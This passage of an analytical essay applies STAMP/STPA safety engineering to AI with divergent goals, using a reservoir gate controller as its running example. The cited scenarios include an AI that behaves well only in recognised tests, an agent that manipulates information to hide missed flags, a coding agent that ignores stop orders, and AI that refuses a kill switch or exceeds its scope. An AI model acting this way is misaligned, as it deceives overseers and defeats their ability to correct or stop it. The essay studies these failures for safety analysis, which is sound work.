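This suggests another way to fit a divergent goal into STAMP. People can have false beliefs about an AI system's goal, even though the goal itself is neither true nor false. If the reservoir's operators think that their gate controller minimises expected cost, but it values only stored water, they are wrong about the process they control. The divergent goal would then involve a flawed process model, but the flaw would be in the operators' beliefs.

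### People as the controller

In Barrett and colleagues' framework, the controller is one or more people, such as the staff of a company that runs an AI service, and the controlled process is a system that contains an AI. The staff can change the AI's instructions, replace it or shut it down, and they learn about it mainly by watching how it behaves. Barrett and colleagues cover only systems in operation and exclude AI systems that act as controllers. They also set alignment aside, so their labels don't explain what has gone wrong inside an AI with a divergent goal.

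In this framework, the process model is the staff's understanding of how the system works. Staff can misunderstand an AI's goals, capabilities, past behaviour or how much it knows about its own situation, among other things. Barrett and colleagues describe six scenarios in which such a misunderstanding leads to a hazard.

In one scenario, people believe they have trained an AI to pursue X, but the reward they wrote favours something slightly different, X′. In another, training produces an AI that pursues a separate goal, Y. Tests don't reveal either problem, because the AI behaves in them much as it would if it pursued X. CoinRun is a simple example of the Y scenario. A developer who had watched the agent only on ordinary levels would have believed it was pursuing the coin.

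In a third scenario, an AI recognises tests, behaves well in them, and pursues its own goals when it is less likely to be caught. Its overseers take the good behaviour as proof that it has the right goals. In the remaining scenarios, people underestimate the AI's capabilities, overestimate them and rely on it for work it can't do, or don't notice that conditions have changed since training.

The correction test applies to people as well as AI systems. Staff would probably have shut down their AI, or never deployed it, if they had known it was pursuing X′ or Y. If so, a false belief explains their unsafe control action, which was to leave the AI running.

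### A kill switch that nobody uses

Barrett and colleagues illustrate their tables with an AI that has "a different set of goals" from those its designers intended and its controllers assumed. The AI complies with control actions only when they support or don't interfere with its own goals. The control action is a kill switch, and the hazard arises because nobody uses it or because the AI runs for too long. Barrett and colleagues give the cause as "Controller process model failure".

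The controller in this example is a person, so the label "flawed process model" means that the person was wrong about the AI's goals. It implies nothing about whether the AI was wrong about anything. The example therefore doesn't directly answer whether a divergent goal is a flawed process model, though it appears to.

The example also combines two situations. If nobody uses the kill switch because everyone believes the AI has the intended goals, the false belief explains the hazard. If somebody uses it and the AI doesn't comply, that person made the right decision and the problem is in the controlled process. Barrett and colleagues have a separate category for control actions that the process fails to carry out. They list the same divergence again when they discuss the controlled process, this time as an AI that pursues goals different from the intended ones.

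In a worked example from Barrett and colleagues, an intelligence agency has an AI agent that monitors chat groups and flags bomb threats, while staff check samples of its work. In one scenario, the agent has developed its own goal of increasing its learning by drawing on the internet and other agents. Misinformation leads it to decide that a certain group is harmless, and it manipulates information so that the staff don't notice the missing flags. Barrett and colleagues classify this as "inadequate operation; flawed process model". The inadequate operation is the agent's, and the flawed process model belongs to the staff, who didn't know that the agent had separate goals or could mislead them.

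However, the agent also has a false belief, since it thinks the group is harmless. An analyst who wrote only "flawed process model" could mean either this belief or the staff's belief about the agent. The two need different repairs, so the analyst has to state whose process model is flawed.

In another scenario that Barrett and colleagues classify as a controller process model failure, the AI has no divergent goal. It understands the system better than the people do, realises that an instruction would breach a safety constraint, and refuses to follow it. The people are wrong about the AI here, as they are in the scenario where its goal diverges.

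### Training as a control action

An AI's goals form during training, a period that Barrett and colleagues do not cover. They note that direct ways of examining an AI, such as studying its internals or testing it for deception, suit development better than operation. The developers are therefore often the overseers best able to discover a divergent goal.

Leveson draws separate control structures for development and operations. In development, managers send requirements and standards to the people who design and build the system, and receive test reports, reviews and hazard analyses in return. When the system is an AI, the developers are the controller and the model in training is the controlled process. The developers' control actions are choosing the data and reward and running the training, and their feedback comes from evaluations.

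In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapt STPA for AI and likewise treat evaluation metrics as feedback. They point out that developers control the data and design choices but not what the model learns, which makes feedback more important than in ordinary programming.

Developers also have process models, and Leveson describes several ways these can be wrong. Developers may be mistaken about the behaviour that safety requires or about the physical laws involved. Programmers' models of the required behaviour may also differ from the engineers' models, which is usually called a software requirements error. In such cases, the software pursues the wrong objective because someone had a false belief about what it was supposed to do.

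The X′ scenario is similar because the developers wrongly think their reward expresses X. The Y scenario is different because, as in CoinRun, it can arise without anyone misunderstanding the requirement. A developer surprised by the CoinRun result would have been wrong about what a correct reward produces when the coin is always in the same place.

Developers can also be wrong about their own working process. The typing error that led to the loss of the Milstar satellite was in a data file called a load tape. It went uncorrected partly because nobody tested the software with the actual tape, and each group thought another group was doing so. An AI company could have a similar gap if the evaluation team assumed somebody else was checking how the model behaves outside the test environment.

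A process model can also go out of date. Leveson gives the example of a pacemaker hazard analysis, which assumed that the patient was an adult who would lie quietly in a doctor's office while the device was programmed. Doctors later began to use pacemakers in children. Leveson wants developers to record such assumptions so that others can check them when conditions change. The developers of the gate controller could record that the reservoir was never close to full during the training years, so that its operators would know not to rely on the test results in a wet year.

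### How much a passed test shows

Leveson cites the basic principle of systems theory that a control system can't perform better than its measuring channel. Evaluations are a large part of that channel for developers, who can still form a false belief even when the results are accurate.

Suppose the gate controller's developers think there is a 10% chance that training has produced a controller that values only stored water. They test it on 1,000 past storms in which heavy inflow was always so unlikely that holding the water was the right choice. A controller with the assigned goal and one that values only stored water would both hold every time, so after 1,000 correct decisions the chance of the wrong goal is still 10%. Developers who conclude that the goal must be right have misread their feedback, although every test report was accurate.

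One better test would do more. If the forecast gives a 0.5 chance of heavy inflow, a controller with the assigned goal releases water and one that values only stored water holds. A single release would therefore rule out the wrong goal, provided that the controller treats the test like any other storm. Suppose instead that half of the controllers with the wrong goal would recognise the test and release water in order to pass. After a pass, the chance of the wrong goal is

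$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 1} \approx 0.05$$

The pass halves the risk but doesn't remove it.

In cases like these, placing the flaw in the overseers' beliefs is accurate and useful. STPA's usual questions about missing or misread feedback lead to sensible requirements. Developers should test the AI in situations where the intended goal and the likely alternatives recommend different actions, make tests hard for the AI to distinguish from real use, and keep monitoring it after release.

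### Where two other studies put the fault

Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three systems, including an artificial pancreas in which a reinforcement learning agent sets a patient's insulin doses. They place the agent's map of its environment in the process model and its reward model in the control algorithm. An agent with a good map and a wrong reward model would then have a flaw in its control algorithm. This placement supports separating goals from beliefs, but they give it only as a short illustration. They also suggest recording changes in a model's internal representations, which might include a learned goal, under the process model.

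Another of their systems warns doctors about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in premature babies. If a wrong alert contributes to a misdiagnosis, they would classify a deficiency in the model's training as an inadequate control algorithm, and a doctor's misunderstanding of the alert as an incorrect process model. A single misdiagnosis can involve both. They add that the warning system's role depends on hospital policy. If doctors must act on its alerts, the system effectively controls them, and a doctor who knows an alert is wrong may not be free to ignore it.

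*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* analyses a coding agent inside an AI company as both a controlled process and a controller. Software engineers and a safety team control the agent, and the agent controls the company's code. One of the agent's unsafe control actions is continuing to write code after an engineer has told it to stop. The study links this action to a false belief about how much the task includes. It also links the action to a learned policy, which is not a false belief, of putting finishing the task above obeying stop signals. For the human controllers, the study lists misleading feedback and excessive trust based on the agent's past performance as causes.

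The separation of these causes is encouraging, but it may not reflect a settled view about goals. The researchers used a language model to help generate about 250 loss scenarios, which they checked, and used another instance of the model to sort the scenarios into general types.

| Study | Where a divergent goal fits | Where an overseer's mistake about the AI fits |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues | Inadequate operation of the controlled process | Controller process model failure |
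| Rismani and colleagues | Control algorithm, if the AI is the controller | Incorrect process model |
| *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* | A learned policy that favours finishing the task | Over-trust or misleading feedback |

### Overseers who know

A divergent goal is not always a flaw in the overseers' process model, because overseers can know about the goal and use the AI anyway. Correcting their beliefs would therefore not always lead them to prevent the hazard.

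The reservoir's operators might discover that the gate controller's only goal is to store water and leave it in charge because a replacement would be expensive. The houses could then flood even though nobody in the control structure has a false belief, since the operators understand the controller's goal and the controller's estimate of the inflow is accurate.

Barrett and colleagues describe overseers who recognise that they should take an AI offline but are unwilling to, because their organisation depends on it for revenue or essential services, or because powerful backers want to keep it running. They classify this unwillingness under the control algorithm. They also note that people who have staked money and reputation on a project may resist acknowledging its problems, in which case a false belief may also be involved.

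*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* has a similar entry for a controller who knows the safe action but would face negative organisational or personal consequences for taking it. It also describes controllers who see the need to act and are willing to, but whose organisation approves the decision too late to prevent the harm.

Overseers may also be uncertain without being mistaken. Suppose the developers correctly put the chance of the wrong goal at 5% after their test. At the reservoir's average costs per storm, 10 with the assigned goal and 20 with the wrong one, the expected cost of using the controller is

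$$0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 20 = 10.5$$

If running the gate by hand would cost 12 per storm, using the controller has the lower expected cost on these figures. But one time in twenty, the developers will have installed a controller that lets the houses flood. Whether that risk was reasonable or reckless depends on what the costs leave out, but the developers' belief was as accurate as the evidence allowed.

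| What the operators believe | What they do | What explains the flood |
|---|---|---|
| The controller minimises expected cost | Leave it in charge | Their false belief and the controller's goal |
| The controller values only stored water | Leave it in charge to save money | Their priorities and the controller's goal |
| The controller values only stored water | Order it to open the gate, and it refuses | The controller's goal |
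| The controller values only stored water | Replace it before the storm | No flood occurs |

An analyst could look further up the hierarchy for a false belief. Perhaps the operators knew but the regulator didn't, and the regulator would have intervened if it had known. That is worth checking, but the regulator might also have known, or had no power to act.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* found a possible example of missing authority in AI companies' published safety frameworks and related documents. These describe a power to pause or restrict a model but don't name anyone who holds it. They do, however, name a role that can approve temporary internal use before an audit is complete. The researchers stress that companies may have assigned the power internally. If a company hadn't, everyone there could know about a divergent goal, and still nobody would be responsible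 for stopping the model.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) attributes the decision to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

This is how the development loop should work. The tests gave OpenAI feedback about the model, and OpenAI withheld the release, a control action that might have led to a hazard. Its process model seems to have been accurate on this point.

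But deciding not to release GPT-6.1 Astra didn't change the model. Unless OpenAI also retrained it, it still tended to exceed its scope. If a divergent goal caused that tendency, the model still had the goal even when the overseers' belief about it was true. Correcting the overseers' process model can therefore prevent a particular hazard without correcting the AI.

The case doesn't establish that the model had a divergent goal. The model might have misunderstood the limits of its authority, or understood them and given them too little weight, and the reported test result is compatible with both explanations. Shelving a public release also doesn't remove the risks of internal use. For example, an internal evaluation led to the attack on Hugging Face.

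### Inadequate control without a faulty part

An engineer who uses STAMP might reply that the analyst should look for inadequate control rather than a faulty part. One of Leveson's examples is the release of toxic gas from a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984. Maintenance workers had not inserted a slip blind, a plate that seals off a pipe. Leveson wants the analyst to ask why they hadn't, and why the refrigeration units, gauges, alarms, safety audits and other controls didn't prevent the disaster.

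The same reasoning applies to a divergent goal. An analyst who writes "the controller wanted the wrong thing" and stops there has only named a faulty component. The analyst should also ask why training produced that goal, why the tests missed it, and why the dam had no automatic spillway. This approach also covers operators who knew about the goal, because they failed to enforce the safety constraint regardless of what they believed.

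This is a good reason not to blame the AI alone, but it doesn't determine how to classify the AI's goal. STAMP treats every accident as a case of inadequate control, so an engineer can't use that description to decide whether to improve the tests, retrain the controller or give somebody the power to switch it off.

Leveson's account of the hierarchy also gives the analyst a reason to examine the AI itself. When a process doesn't carry out a correct order, she notes, it may itself control something lower down and have the same kinds of flaws as any other controller. If the operators order the gate controller to release water and it doesn't, the analyst has to examine its inputs, process model and control algorithm.

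The gate controller might have misread the order, or wrongly believed it came from someone without the authority to give it. Clearer orders or a better way to verify them would then help. But if the controller understood the order, accepted it as genuine and kept the gate shut to save water, the operators need to retrain it, replace it or open the gate another way.
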